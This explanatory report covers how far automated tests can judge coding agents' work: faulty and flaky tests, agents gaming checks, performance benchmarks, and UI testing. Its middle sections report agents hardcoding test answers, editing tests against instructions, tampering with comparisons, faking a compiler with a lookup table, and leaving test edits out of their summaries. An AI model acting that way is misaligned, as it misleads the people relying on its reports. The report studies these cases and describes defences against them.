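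Datacurve, which publishes a competing benchmark, used a model to judge attempts at 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. ProPakistani (2026) reports that the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. VentureBeat reports that the tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of all attempts. The two percentages add up to about a third, so they are probably shares of all attempts. If so, the tests rejected nearly three correct solutions for every wrong one they accepted. Datacurve benefits from finding faults in a competitor, and its model may have misjudged some attempts.

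Overly strict tests do less harm when the agent can read them and copy a name such as `get_annotation`. FrontierCode tries to avoid the problem by having a model adjust its tests to each patch's function names and error messages before running them. This prevents some correct patches from failing, but the model could also change a test so much that it no longer catches a real fault.

### When tests fail by chance

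A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the code. For example, a test might wait one second for a page to load, which is long enough on a quiet server but not on a busy one. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research on 51 open-source projects that found three main causes: waits like this one, parts of a program that run at the same time, and tests that depend on the order they run in.

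Even rare chance failures add up across a large test suite. If each of n tests fails by chance with probability p, and the failures are independent, then:

chance that a correct change is green = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 500 tests each fail by chance once in 1,000 runs, independently of one another, a correct change will pass all of them about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰). With 2,000 such tests, it will pass them all about 14% of the time. For a correct change to pass all 500 tests 99% of the time, each test could fail by chance only about once in 50,000 runs.

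Chance failures do not make a green result less trustworthy, though they do make a red one less informative. They block correct and incorrect changes at the same rate, so the share of green changes that are correct stays the same.

In the example with 500 tests, retrying the failed tests once raises the chance that a correct change ends up green from 61% to 99.95%. However, retries also hide real faults that appear only some of the time. If a change introduces a timing bug that makes a test fail on half of its runs, one retry lowers the chance of catching the bug from 50% to 25%.

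The 99.95% figure is also optimistic, because chance failures often have a lasting cause such as a network outage. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) studied 1,960 Java projects and found 52,610 CI runs that someone had repeated, excluding those that had only been waiting for approval. In 67.7% of these, a job both passed and failed on the same code. The share among all CI runs is surely much lower, since people tend to repeat the runs they distrust. But about half of the projects were affected, and 10,406 runs changed their result only after two or more repeats, so a second failure in a row does not prove that the fault is real.

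Large companies also have flaky tests. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites a Google finding that flakiness caused 84% of test switches from passing to failing after a change was merged into the main code.

Other failures are repeatable but have nothing to do with the change, such as when a colleague's earlier change broke the build. In *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026) found 10,316 failures across seven Apache projects that developers had apparently described as unrelated to their changes. The median time before a developer said so was between four and five hours, though this includes time when nobody was looking into the failure. Rerunning the test does not help with these failures, but running it on the code from before the change does, because a failure there shows that the change was not the cause.

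Agents may also add flaky tests of their own. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used a program to scan tests for patterns that often cause flakiness, such as random values and careless use of files. The program flagged agents' tests at a rate of 0.435 and people's tests at 0.301. A flagged test is not necessarily flaky, so the higher rate suggests a greater risk but doesn't measure how often the tests fail.

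### What an agent may do with a meaningless failure

A developer who has worked on a project for years often knows which tests to ignore. An unattended agent usually doesn't, unless someone has written it down. Ge and Zhang and Huang and colleagues studied CI failures in general and not how agents respond to them, but several responses are plausible:

- The agent edits code that was already correct. With the 500 tests above, the next run is green 61% of the time after any harmless edit, so the agent may conclude that the edit fixed the problem and leave it in the pull request.
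- It keeps looking for a fault until it runs out of time or money, and returns nothing even though its first version was right.
- It loosens the test's condition or disables the test, as Spotify's agent sometimes did. The next section covers agents that do this to tests that are right.
- It reruns the test and carries on if it passes. This is often the best response, but an agent that does it after every failure will miss faults that appear only some of the time.

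A team can prevent some of this by running the tests several times on the unchanged code before it assigns the task, then telling the agent which ones failed. A few runs will expose only the tests that fail often, since one that fails once in 1,000 runs will almost certainly pass every time. The agent therefore also needs instructions to rerun any unexpectedly failing test alone, try it on the old code if it fails again, and report any failure it cannot trace to its own change. Huang and colleagues also suggest inspecting the CI logs, which may show a network fault or missing package, so the agent needs permission to read them.

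## When do agents satisfy the check instead of the request?

An agent that can't pass a test by doing the requested work may find another way to pass it. This seems to be rare when the tests are sound and the agent can solve the task. When no correct change can pass the tests, some models cheat in more than half of cases and others almost never do. How often agents cheat also depends heavily on how the task is worded, what access they have to the tests and whether they have a way to report a faulty one.

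### The shortcuts agents take

The fix for the leap-year bug has to make `is_leap(2024)` return true. An agent could pass that test without fixing the bug by adding one line, `if year == 2024: return True`. The site would then accept 29 February 2024 but still refuse 29 February 2028.

Researchers have recorded several kinds of shortcut:

- The agent writes code that recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected answers, as in the line above.
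- It weakens, skips or deletes a test. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, describe a test that required two values to be different. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed it to require that they be the same, although its instructions said not to modify tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds changes to stored sample data and expected outputs, which may sit outside the test files.
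- It silences an error instead of fixing it. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, lists code that catches a failure and hides it, and the removal of whatever feature was failing.
- It tampers with the comparison. In one Django task, GPT-5 wrapped an error code in an object that Python treats as equal to any piece of text, so every test of that code passed. In another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted how often a function had run and returned a different answer the second time.

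*The Verification Horizon* also lists agents that search a project's history for the eventual fix. That spoils a benchmark, but in a real project the team may want the agent to reuse an existing fix.

Models differ in how they cheat. When Zhong and colleagues classified the cheating on one set of tasks by method, they found that Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all the main methods.

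### Gaming and honest but incomplete work

A wrong patch can pass a check even when the agent isn't gaming it. The earlier fix for the leap-year bug, `year % 4 == 0`, fails for 2100, but it is an attempt at the general rule. Vaid (2026) makes the same distinction in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Code counts as cheating if it names specific test inputs, adjusts a value against the stated rules to satisfy a test, or modifies the test file, but a general formula that happens to fit the visible tests counts as honest.

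The US standards agency NIST uses a broader definition in its evaluations of AI models. It covers any solution that violates what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model knew or should have known. This suits someone who wants to know if a score can be trusted.

A maintainer deciding whether to merge can also ignore the agent's motives, because both leap-year patches are wrong. The motives do matter for what to do next, because a new test for 2100 would probably lead an honest agent to correct its rule, while an agent that special-cases inputs could just add another exception.

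It is harder to tell whether an agent has gamed a test when the test itself is wrong. In Gomez's experiments, described below, agents working under ordinary instructions edited test files in 35 runs. In 30 of these, the agents submitted correct code that the original test would or might have rejected. Gomez still counts all 35 as gaming, because an edit to a test file is unambiguous, while whether the code is judged correct can depend on who or what checks it.

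### Large programs that pass only the visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of larger programs. Each of their 30 tasks asks an agent to write a whole system, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features that the description says must work together. For a database, the visible tests separately cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The measure is:

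gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but many did much worse on the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the two pass rates and found that the level exceeded by only one run in ten grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero.

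Most of the gap between visible and held-out test results looks like incomplete work, although Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking. When they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features could not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join.

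Some gap would appear even if no agent gamed the tests, because a test that needs several features is harder to pass than a test that needs one. If each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a test that needs three of them passes about 86% of the time (0.95³), nine points below the rate for a single feature.

Carlini's C compiler is better evidence that a gap can arise without gaming. The agents that wrote it had not worked against SpecBench's visible tests, so they could not have gamed them. The compiler still passed 97.8% of those tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. According to Zhao and colleagues, the main test suite used to develop the compiler contained only valid programs.

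SpecBench produced one extreme case of gaming, also on a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run discarded that compiler because it kept only the version with the best score on the visible tests.

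Showing agents more tests did not reliably close the gap between their scores on visible and held-out tests. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one accounts for about nine points. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. SpecBench is therefore good evidence that visible tests can overstate how well a large program works, but it doesn't reliably measure how often agents cheat.

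### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

To measure cheating directly, researchers need tasks on which every honest attempt fails. Zhong and colleagues made such tasks in 2025 by altering the tests in SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. They used two methods:

1. Change one expected value. A test that required `f(2)` to equal 4 now requires it to equal 5.
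2. Add the wrong test beside the original, so that `f(2)` must equal both 4 and 5.

A model altered the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers removed any altered test that the original human fix still passed. They instructed agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the contradictory tasks, and o3 passed 49%. Models cheated far less on contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one wrong value. Models also cheated more on SWE-bench tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty does not explain these rates.

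Some of these agents may have trusted the test more than the description. Tests in real projects often contain details that the issue leaves out, such as the exact words of a warning, and in those cases an agent is right to follow the test. Trust in the tests would help explain why GPT-5 passed fewer tasks when the tests openly contradicted each other.

More recent models vary widely. In November 2026, Vaid reported 17 experiments at Harvard Business School, most of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents received contest problems from ImpossibleBench with one wrong expected value. Their instructions were not to modify tests or special-case inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task.

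When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In a later experiment, Vaid told lone agents that the system would label code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. In the comparison group, 4 of 68 cheated. Those agents were not told about the label, but they also believed they were part of a team whose record was still empty, so the label was not the only difference between the groups. Even so, developers who automatically merge changes that pass the tests may want to leave this out of the task description.

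Seeing another agent's cheat had an even larger effect. Among agents working in teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. No cheating in 84 cases is still compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 4%, and all the tasks were short programming problems.

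Gomez used nine contest problems whose tests were faulty by accident. Most of these tests reject valid answers because they compare the output with one particular solution. Eight models gamed the tests in 23.6% of runs on average, with rates from 8.9% for Kimi K2.7 Code to 55.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This average overstates the rate for models in general, because Gomez had dropped six others that rarely cheated. Across all 14 models, the rate was about 15%. On similar problems with correct tests, it was close to zero.

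Some newer models may also be better at staying within limits when a task is impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted scope in 48% of cases in a test of hard or impossible tasks, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Overstepping permissions is related to test gaming but not the same.

### Why valid and faulty tests give such different rates

TDFlow, which repairs bugs by working to pass a given set of tests, produced far less cheating. Han and colleagues had three programmers inspect its 800 runs with human-written tests, and the programmers found cheating in seven, or 0.9%.

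The main reason is probably that TDFlow could usually pass the tests honestly. If agents game a test only after failing to pass it honestly, then:

share of tasks gamed = q × g

Here q is the share of tasks that the agent can't pass honestly, and g is the chance that it games the test on such a task. ImpossibleBench sets q to 1, so its results measure g directly. TDFlow's success rates imply that only about 60 of its runs ended without an honest solution. The seven gamed runs are about 12% of these, higher than the 7% that Vaid found for lone agents.

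TDFlow's g would probably have been higher without its safeguards. Its patches could not change the test folders, its agents could see only the project's own files, and messages throughout the run reminded them to fix the underlying problem. The programmers may also have missed subtle cases.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) also found that whether agents gamed the tests depended on the task, in this case when they worked on AI research. No agent did so when trying to improve a model's results on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam, but most did on a benchmark of tool use. The agents that cheated the most usually read which test questions a model had failed and wrote training examples to cover them.

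A team can use the formula to estimate its own risk. Suppose a tenth of its tasks have a test that no correct change can pass, and the agent can do all the others. If the agent games 7% of those tests, about 0.7% of all tasks end with a gamed pass. If it games 44%, as Vaid's agents did after reading the sentence about acceptance, about 4.4% do. Repairing faulty tests before assigning work lowers q, and the defences below mostly lower g or catch gamed passes.

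### Which defences work?

Held-out tests are the most direct defence, because an agent can't special-case inputs it has never seen. They exposed the 2,900-line lookup table at once. In ImpossibleBench, hiding all the tests from agents cut the cheating rate to nearly zero, but it also lowered their success on the original, solvable tasks because they lost the tests' feedback. A team can instead hold back only some of the tests, as Gomez did with 30% of those for each problem.

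Held-out tests are less useful for identifying cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that these tests added very little to what an AI judge had already detected. A failed held-out test may mean that the agent cheated, that it made an honest mistake or that the held-out test is faulty too. Any of these is a reason to review the change again before merging it.

Making test files read-only lets agents keep the feedback from tests but stops them from editing the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that this worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Read-only files don't prevent special-casing or altered comparisons, however, and hardcoded answers made up 50 of the 85 gamed runs under ordinary instructions in Gomez's experiments. Protection also helps much more with some models than with others, since two Gemini models made 85 of the 95 test-file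 edits across Gomez's four main conditions. Read-only files are a problem when a request changes what the software should do, because someone then has to update the old tests.

Permission to report a faulty test gives the agent something else to do when it can't pass. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging it for a person. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Gomez compared several versions of the idea, with 360 runs of each:

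| What the agent received | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 23.6% |
| A short instruction not to game the tests | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting problems to a person | 15.0% |
| A policy listing forbidden shortcuts | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and agents solved about as many problems as before. Of the 154 reports they filed, 153 named the actual fault, so a team can also use the reports to find which tests to repair. The two Gemini models continued to cheat, in 24.4% and 17.8% of runs. The short instruction alone had doubled the rate for one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 24.4% to 48.9%. The study used only nine problems, so the exact figures may not carry over to other work.

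The wording of the instructions also affects how often agents cheat. On contradictory contest problems, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when Zhong and colleagues told it only to follow the description and leave the tests alone. The rate fell to 1% when they also told it to look for flawed tests, stop if it found one and not tailor its code to pass the tests. But permission to stop doesn't always prevent cheating. Vaid's agents were allowed to stop in every experiment, and 30 of 68 still cheated after reading that passing code would be accepted.

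By contrast, letting agents resubmit after a failure increased cheating on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%, averaged over the models that Zhong and colleagues tested. It also raised honest success on SWE-bench from 80% to 83%. An agent told to "keep going until the tests pass" therefore needs a way to stop when the tests are wrong.

Independent review catches most cheats in short programs. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. In ImpossibleBench, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where changes can span several files. In one case, the task was to make Django prefer new option names over outdated ones, but the altered test required the reverse. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied the test and described the result as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted that explanation. These monitors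 were 2025 models, so current ones may catch more.

A rejected cheat can still lead other agents to cheat if they can see it. Of the 172 agents in Vaid's review experiment, 59 cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had almost always rejected. Vaid suggests labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A team running several agents on one codebase may also want to hide rejected attempts from the other agents, though Vaid did not test this.

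### What agents leave out of their reports

Agents usually don't mention a changed test or an unsolved problem in their summaries. They edited test files in 95 runs across Gomez's four main conditions, but mentioned it in the submitted answer in only three. Many had noticed that something was wrong. Over all 1,800 runs, agents raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments 44% of the time, but in the submitted answer only 12% of the time.

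An agent's report that everything passed is weak evidence, even if it includes the test output, because an edited test can also print a pass. A team can detect edits without relying on the report by comparing the test files from before and after the run. Gomez's software did this by computing a digital fingerprint of each file at both points. The team can then run the original tests on the agent's code to see whether it passes without the edits.

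## Can performance work be judged by a pass-or-fail test?

A pass-or-fail test can judge a speed-up if someone has chosen a realistic workload, measured how much the timings vary and decided how large a gain is worth having. Agents' changes seldom come with such a test. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Merged, Not Measured* that only 11% of agents' performance fixes in open-source projects included any performance test or benchmark. When they re-ran a sample of the fixes, many did not produce the claimed gain.

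### Why a stopwatch is not enough

Ordinary tests do not measure speed, so Carlini's C compiler could pass nearly all of them and still produce slow programs.

The same program takes a different time on every run, which can make a timing test unreliable. Run time varies because other programs compete for the processor and memory, and because the data the program needs is only sometimes already in the processor's fast cache. Qi and colleagues review earlier studies of this problem. One found that the order in which a build tool joins compiled files can change run time enough to make a speed-up look like a slowdown. Another found that run-to-run variation on cloud machines ranged from 0.03% to over 100%, and that a 10% slowdown could be detected only when both versions of a program ran on the same machine in random order.

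The result also depends on the workload. In the Java library java-util, an agent changed a key lookup from checking every key in turn to a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to check. The new version was 9% slower on the four keys in the pull request's own test but 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how many keys users normally store.

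A faster version may also behave differently. Binary search works only on sorted data, and the new java-util code failed to find keys inserted in descending order. The project merged the change and fixed the fault later.

### What happened when researchers re-ran agents' fixes

Qi and colleagues started with 71,677 pull requests that six agents had opened by October 2025. A text filter, language models and then three of the researchers narrowed these down to 1,262 fixes that mainly aimed to make software more efficient, from 582 repositories. The most common method was caching, or storing a result so that the program doesn't have to compute it again.

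Projects merged 57% of the 1,105 performance fixes whose pull requests had closed, close to the 55.4% for performance work in the earlier sample. They merged 51% of the fixes that included a performance test or benchmark as evidence of a speed-up and 58% of those that changed no tests, a gap that could be due to chance. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected pull requests. How often a project had merged agents' earlier pull requests mattered much more than evidence of a speed-up. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%.

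Some of the performance tests were too lenient to be useful. In rsbuild, a web build tool, Copilot added a test that gave a function 100 milliseconds to process 100 file paths. The original code needed about 41 microseconds, so the function could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

Qi and colleagues then re-ran two groups of fixes, using different methods for each:

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
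|---|---|---|
| How they chose the fixes | At random from those that reported a measurement | By hand from those that changed a test and were practical to run |
| Fixes re-run | 23 | 30 |
| Runs of each version | 3 | 12 at each of three workload sizes |
| What counted as success | At least half of the claimed gain | A statistically clear gain of at least 5%, consistent with any number claimed |
| Succeeded | 6 | 18 |
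| Gained less than claimed | 4 | 3 |
| Failed | 13 | 9 |

Of the 13 rejected fixes that failed, six made the software slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one did not contain the change in its description. An rsbuild fix described as a two- to sevenfold speed-up took 2.5 times as long as the old code on 1,000 paths. Of the nine merged fixes that failed, three were slower and six gained less than 5% or showed no clear gain.

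For the merged fixes, the researchers also generated tests for the changed lines and compared the outputs of the old and new code. Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed the software's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was supposed to handle. One data store, for example, crashed when a program registered its 32nd type of component. The pull requests' own tests included none of these inputs. Those tests were also poor evidence of speed, because of the 28 test sets that could run on the old code, 17 passed on it too.

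These figures come with several limits:

- The two groups are not comparable, so the results cannot show whether maintainers are good at recognising fixes that work.
- For 16 of the 23 rejected fixes, an AI agent had to invent a workload, which may not have been the one where the fix helps.
- With only 23 fixes, the true success rate among similar rejected fixes could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 48%.
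- The merged sample favoured small, self-contained changes, whose gains disappear most easily, so nine failures in 30 may overstate the usual rate.
- All the fixes date from October 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may do better.

### How benchmarks score speed-ups

GSO, SWE-fficiency and SWE-Perf all use past changes in which human developers made real software faster. An agent gets the code from before the change and tries to speed it up. Each benchmark turns the timings into a score differently:

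| Benchmark | Tasks | What it times | How it scores the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | Performance tests, some of them hidden | Solved if the patch is correct and achieves at least 95% of the human speed-up |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | A workload script that the agent can see | The agent's speed-up divided by the human's, combined across tasks |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | The project's own unit tests | The reduction in run time that a statistical test supports |

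The best model in the original 2025 results on GSO solved less than 5% of the tasks (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, *GSO*). By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41.2%, according to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026). On SWE-fficiency, the best public score at that time was 0.225, by Claude Opus 4.5. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* lists 0.348 for MiniMax M3 in June 2026. SWE-Perf had no comparable public results for agents as of April 2026.

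A score of 0.348 seems to mean that the agent achieves about a third of the human speed-up. But SWE-fficiency uses a harmonic mean, which gives the worst tasks far more weight than the others. If r is the agent's speed-up divided by the human's on one task, the score for N tasks is:

score = N / Σ [1 / max(r, 0.001)]

Suppose an agent matches the human on 497 of the 498 tasks and gets the minimum value, 0.001, on the last. Its score is 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33. Chen, Sun and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human speed-up on the median task but scored only 0.155 overall. The two benchmarks also rank models differently. Of eight models with public results on both, GPT-5 came second on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO.

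To test how stable the benchmarks are, Chen, Sun and colleagues re-ran the human patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The patches met their benchmark's original standard in every run on 411 of the 498 SWE-fficiency tasks, 39 of the 102 GSO tasks and 11 of the 140 SWE-Perf tasks. SWE-Perf's timings were no noisier than the others', but its median human patch changed run time by only 0.03%, while repeated measurements typically varied by 1.4 percentage points. The change was probably so small because SWE-Perf times existing unit tests, which may barely use the code that the developer made faster. A team that times its own unit tests could have the same problem.

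Newer benchmarks suggest that current agents usually keep a program correct but vary widely in how much faster they make it. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs and checked the results on inputs the agents had not seen. Of the 512 results, 472 were correct, but only 346 of those were also at least 1.25 times as fast as the original. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, cutting run time by an average of 67.4%. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 18 optimisation tasks with a pass-or-fail speed threshold. Of the steps that did not earn full credit, 88.2% produced correct output but were too slow.

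Accelerate Bench also shows a weakness of testing each change separately. In one program, a change made the code only 1.01 times as fast by itself, but 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place. It would have failed a test on its own.

### How to build a performance gate

A performance gate is an automatic check that a change must pass on both speed and correctness. It can also give an agent useful feedback, as Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *PerfAgent*. Their system shows the agent which parts of the program take the most time. After each submission, it runs the relevant tests, measures the speed-up and prompts the agent to continue, for up to five rounds. With GPT-5.1, it matched the human speed-up on 39.2% of GSO tasks. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent system, did so on 19.6% with the same model. The two systems differ in other ways, so the feedback may not explain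 the whole gain.

A team could build a gate in six steps:

1. **Choose a fixed workload.** Use recorded requests or data from real use, in several sizes, and hide some of the inputs from the agent. Time the whole operation that users wait for, not just the function that the agent changed.
2. **Check correctness.** Run the existing tests, then give both versions many inputs and compare their outputs. For numerical code, someone must decide how large a rounding difference is acceptable.
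3. **Compare the old version with itself.** This shows how much timings vary when nothing has changed. When Liu and colleagues did this, the unchanged programs appeared to run at between 0.923 and 1.017 times their original speed.
4. **Run both versions on the same machine in random order.** Start a new process each time. If all the old runs came first and a backup started halfway through, the new version would look slower than it is.
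5. **Decide how many runs to make.** The number depends on how much the timings vary and how small a gain the team wants to detect.
6. **Set the pass rule in advance.** Otherwise it is tempting to keep adding runs until the result looks good.

For the fifth step, a standard formula gives the approximate number of runs for each version:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variation / gain)²

The variation is the standard deviation of the run times as a percentage of their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With 10% variation and a 5% gain, n = 2 × 7.85 × 2², or about 63 runs per version. If each run takes 30 seconds, the 126 runs for both versions take 63 minutes, longer than a Copilot session.

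| Gain to detect | Runs per version with 10% variation | Runs per version with 5% variation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63 | 16 |
| 2% | 393 | 99 |
| 1% | 1,570 | 393 |

Halving the variation cuts the number of runs to a quarter, so a quiet, dedicated machine may cost less than many runs on a busy one. Larger gains also take far fewer runs to detect. With 10% variation, detecting a 10% gain takes 16 runs per version. By the same formula and at the same level of variation, the three runs that Qi and colleagues gave each rejected fix could reliably detect only gains well above 20%.

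With 63 runs per version, the new version passes if it measures at least 3.5% faster. A change with a true gain of 5% then passes about 80% of the time, and a change with no effect passes about 2.5% of the time. Requiring a measured gain of 5% would reject about half of the changes whose true gain is exactly 5%, however many runs the team made.

The 2.5% figure applies to a single attempt. If an agent submits ten versions that have no effect, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Choosing the fastest of several versions creates the same problem, because that version may just have had lucky timings. The team should time the final version again and base its decision only on the new runs.

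The formula assumes that runs are independent and that their times are roughly normally distributed. Occasional very slow runs can distort the mean, which is one reason to compare medians, as Qi and colleagues did.

Agents can also game a speed test. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, from the team behind GSO, describes models that stored the results of repeated calls, tailored their code to the test inputs or deleted features. Even with GSO's strict threshold, the team found such tricks in 1% to 5% of cases. If a workload makes the same call 100 times, an agent can make 99 of those calls almost instant by storing the first result, but this helps users only if they repeat calls too. Varying the inputs and hiding part of the workload make such tricks harder.

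Some performance work can be tested with counts instead of a timer. A program can count database queries, memory allocations or page redraws, and these counts often stay the same from run to run. In one fix that Qi and colleagues tested, memory allocations per operation fell from 218 to 27, so a test could require no more than 30. But fewer allocations don't guarantee that users will notice a difference, so someone still has to confirm that the count matters.

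### Which performance tasks can agents take?

A team can use a pass-or-fail test to delegate work on an operation it already knows is slow, if it has a realistic workload and can compare the outputs before and after the change. The best candidates are operations with large potential gains, such as a page that makes a separate database query for every row, or a function that slows down sharply as its input grows. A recent slowdown is also suitable, because the earlier version supplies both the expected output and the target speed.

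The scheduling software Cal.com had a function that took about 6 seconds to find free time slots across hundreds of date ranges. The coding agent Devin reported cutting this to about 70 milliseconds and added a test with a limit of 2 seconds. A gain that large is obvious after a few runs. The test would catch a return to the old code, but the function could become more than 20 times slower than Devin's version and still pass. A tighter limit, or a direct comparison with the current version, would protect more of the gain.

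Work that yields only small gains is less suitable for an unattended agent. A 1% saving may be valuable to a company with thousands of servers, but detecting it takes a machine with very little background activity or a very large number of runs. Work whose benefit appears only under live traffic is also difficult to test, because the team can't easily repeat the same conditions for the old and new versions.

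A pass-or-fail test also cannot show what is worth speeding up. If a function accounts for 2% of the time a page takes to load, making it ten times faster saves only 1.8% of the loading time. The change would easily pass a test of the function alone, but a test of the whole page, with 10% variation between runs, would need nearly 500 runs per version to detect the difference. Chen, Sun and colleagues point out that current benchmarks often give the agent the slow code or workload, so it doesn't have to choose what to speed up. In production, engineers usually have to find the bottleneck first and judge whether removing it would help. An agent can take the measurements, but someone has to weigh the time saved against extra memory use and code that is harder to maintain.

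Even a large, real speedup may be useless. In a monitoring project called Thoth, Copilot postponed loading some large libraries until the program received its first INIT command, and reported that the initial load time fell from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer rejected the change because "there is always an INIT", so every session would still have to load the libraries a moment later. The change would have passed a test that timed only the initial load. Timing a whole session might have revealed the problem, but only someone who knew how people use the program could have known to test that.

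## Can user experience and taste be checked automatically?

A program can check many parts of an interface, such as whether a button saves a form. People have to judge whether the page makes sense to a newcomer or looks good, and trained designers often disagree. Code quality also includes some things a program can check and others that people have to judge.

| Part of the work | What a program can test | What it leaves open |
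|---|---|---|
| Forms and buttons | Save stores the new values | Whether users realise they have to press Save |
| Text on the page | It fits its box | Whether it answers the reader's question |
| Colour and spacing | Contrast meets a standard, and gaps follow a grid | Whether the page looks good |
| Order of steps | Each step leads to the next | Whether that order makes sense |
| Names in code | They follow the project's pattern | Whether they describe what the code does |
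| Structure of code | No duplicated blocks or unused functions | Whether the divisions will suit later changes |
| Readability of code | Functions stay under a length limit | Whether a newcomer can follow them |

For example, a function called `is_valid` that also writes to the database satisfies any naming rule, but its name misleads everyone who calls it.

### Browser tests, accessibility checkers and screenshots

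A browser-driven test uses a program such as Playwright to operate a page as a user would:

```python
page.goto("/settings")
page.get_by_label("Email").fill("ana@example.com")
page.get_by_role("button", name="Save").click()
expect(page.get_by_text("Changes saved")).to_be_visible()
```

This test would also pass if the page showed the message without saving anything, so a better version reloads the page and checks that the new address is still there. The test would also wrongly fail if a designer renamed the button "Update". Neither version can check whether a person would notice the button.

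An accessibility checker scans a page for breaches of written rules, such as a form field with no label. The best-known rules are the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which set a minimum contrast between text and background:

contrast = (luminance of the lighter colour + 0.05) / (luminance of the darker colour + 0.05)

Normal text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5. On white, the grey `#767676` scores 4.54 and passes, while `#777777` scores 4.48 and fails, although hardly anyone could tell them apart. A readable label passes even if its words are wrong. A scan of the page as it first loads misses error messages and dialogs that appear later, so a team needs to repeat the scan at several points during a browser test.

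Programs can also check some design conventions. For *AUV-Bench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with three senior designers to write rules for web pages. Gaps should be 4, 12 or a multiple of 8 pixels, lines should have at most 85 characters, and the main, secondary and accent colours should cover about 60%, 30% and 10% of the page. A dull page can follow all these rules, and the researchers still recruited 51 designers to judge how pages looked.

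Screenshot comparison takes three steps:

1. Open the page at a fixed size with fixed data and take a picture.
2. Count the pixels that differ from a reference picture.
3. Fail the change if the count exceeds a set tolerance.

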